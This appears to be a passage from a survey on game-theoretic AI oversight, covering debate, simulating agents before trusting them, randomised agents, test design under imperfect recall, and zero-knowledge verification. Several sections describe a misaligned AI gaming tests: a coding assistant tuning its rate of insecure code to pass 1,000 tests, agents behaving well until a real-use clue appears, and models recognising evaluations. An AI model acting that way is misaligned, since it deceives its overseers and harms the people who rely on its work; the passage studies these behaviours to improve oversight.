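Cross-examination does not help if the opponent doesn't know where its own argument is wrong. A dishonest debater can present an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), later work addresses this problem with a different protocol, prover-estimator debate. That protocol requires that the final answer not depend on small changes in the debaters' probability estimates.

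### Simulating an agent before trusting it

People can also run a copy of an agent to find out what it will do before relying on it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other.

In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses everything and Bobble gains $150,000. Alice expects it to defect, so she declines and neither side gains anything.

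Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI. If she does, she trusts the AI only if the simulated copy cooperates. The AI cannot find out whether she has simulated it, or at least cannot react to finding out. The table shows the gains in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| Alice's choice | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust without simulating | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
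| Simulate first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the AI always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then gain by making it defect. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Suppose the AI defects with probability d. In thousands of dollars, Alice expects 25 − 125d if she trusts it blindly and 18 − 25d if she simulates it. These are equal when d is 7%, and she then expects to gain $16,250. Bobble gets 25 if the AI cooperates. If it defects, he gets 150 when Alice trusts it blindly and nothing when she simulates it. Cooperating and defecting are therefore equally good for Bobble when Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five, and he then expects to gain $25,000.

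A cheaper simulation makes the AI defect less often but does not make Alice simulate more often. At a price of $1,000, the AI would defect only 1% of the time and Alice would expect to gain $23,750, but she would still simulate five times in six. If a simulation cost more than $20,000, it would not be worth the money. Even at $7,000 there is another equilibrium in which the AI usually defects and Alice walks out, so the option to simulate makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

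Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation can benefit both sides whenever a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors, only the simulator benefits. In some other games, only the simulated player benefits, because it can commit to a move that suits it. Simulation can also hurt both sides when cooperation depends on privacy. For example, a company whose agent holds trade secrets may refuse to do business with a partner that can simulate the agent.

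### Agents with unpredictable randomness

These results assume that Alice learns exactly what the AI will do, as she would if the copy and the real AI used the same coins. If the real AI uses fresh coins, Alice can learn only the probabilities of its choices, even from a perfect copy. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that simulation then no longer helps in the basic trust game.

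In the game above, Bobble could make an AI that cooperates 80% of the time. Alice's expected gain from trusting it is 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 = 0, so once she has paid $7,000 for the simulation, she has no reason to walk out. But she would gain nothing from the simulation, so she doesn't run it, and without it she has no reason to trust the AI. Kovařík and colleagues proved that this kind of simulation never helps when the agent can respond to the simulator's move.

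Having a safer alternative to full trust can help Alice. In another version of the game, full trust gives each side $20,000 if the AI cooperates, but lets the AI steal $100,000 if it defects. Partial trust reduces these amounts to $10,000 and $25,000, and the AI cannot tell how far Alice trusts it. Alice prefers partial trust if the AI cooperates less than 75/85 of the time, or about 88.2%. The AI earns more from full trust, so it has a reason to cooperate at least that often.

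If a simulation costs $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble uses the 88.2% AI with probability 92% and an AI that always defects with probability 8%. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without checking. Alice's expected gain is about $3,400, and Bobble's is about $17,200. Simulation with unpredictable coins can also help when the players need to coordinate or when the agent must keep its exact choice private.

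Language models usually use fresh randomness on each run, so test runs can show how often a model makes a choice but not what it will choose next. Sampling with a fixed seed could make the choice predictable, but only if the test has exactly the same context as the real run.

### Tests that an agent cannot recognise

A test is also less informative if the agent can tell that it is a test. Restoring the agent afterwards erases its memory of the test, a kind of forgetting that game theorists call imperfect recall. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that an agent with imperfect recall may do better by choosing at random, which a single agent that remembers everything never needs to do.

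*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such an agent. A company plans to use a coding assistant 10,000 times. It first runs 1,000 tests and rejects the assistant if it writes insecure code in any of them. If the assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time regardless of the tests, its chance of passing would be less than 1 in 20,000.

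A misaligned assistant might instead choose its rate of insecure code, p, strategically. If it cannot recognise tests and benefits only from insecure code in real use, it chooses p to maximise

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p.

The best choice is about 1 in 1,000. The assistant then passes about 37% of the time and writes insecure code about ten times in real use. With 10,000 tests, it would still pass about 37% of the time but write insecure code only about once. In this model, more tests therefore reduce the harm without making the company more likely to catch the assistant. If each secure answer in real use also gave the assistant more than about a thousandth of what it gains from an insecure one, 1,000 tests would be enough to make it always write secure code.

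*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows that a developer who commits to a testing plan can add tests until harm from a misaligned AI is as unlikely as desired. If the developer cannot commit to one, tests help only if the AI has imperfect recall.

Occasional clues about whether a task is real can undermine these results, and clues that appear only in real use can be worse for the tester than clues that appear only in tests. If real tasks often contain a clue that never appears in a test, a misaligned agent can behave well until it sees that clue, and so pass any number of tests. If clues appear often in tests but rarely in real use, an agent that sees none may conclude that the task is real and misbehave, so a sufficiently realistic test can catch it. The tests also fail to catch harm that the tester cannot recognise.

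Restoring an agent does not remove what it learned in training, which may include published tests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that safety testing depends on agents being unable to tell a simulation from the real world. According to Kovařík and colleagues, by 2025 language models in public use had sometimes recognised that they were being evaluated, or even what the evaluation was for.

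### Checking an agent's work on secret data

An examiner sometimes has to check an agent's work without seeing the data behind it. For example, an employer may want to verify an AI's conclusion that an employee is fit to work at heights, but should not see the employee's medical records. Chiesa and colleagues proved that no zero-knowledge protocol can do this for every computation that relies on an outside source, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test.

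Suppose a company claims that its molecule passes every laboratory test, but wants to keep the structure secret. A dishonest company could pick a structure at random, make up perfect results for it, and otherwise follow the protocol. The verifier can discover the fraud only by testing that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. A protocol that lets the verifier catch dishonest companies therefore also reveals the secrets of honest ones. The proof models the test results as random and independent, and changes the results that the prover uses without rewinding the AI. The same limit applies to debate, because the opponent and the judge can together act as the verifier.

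If the laboratory signs its results, the company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a complete set of signed results without revealing them. The security argument for this protocol uses an extractor that can rewind the prover to an earlier point with the same random tape. An examiner who can rewind the real AI in the same way may be able to recover the secret data. A company that lets outsiders rewind its agent for safety tests should therefore not let them rewind it during such a proof.
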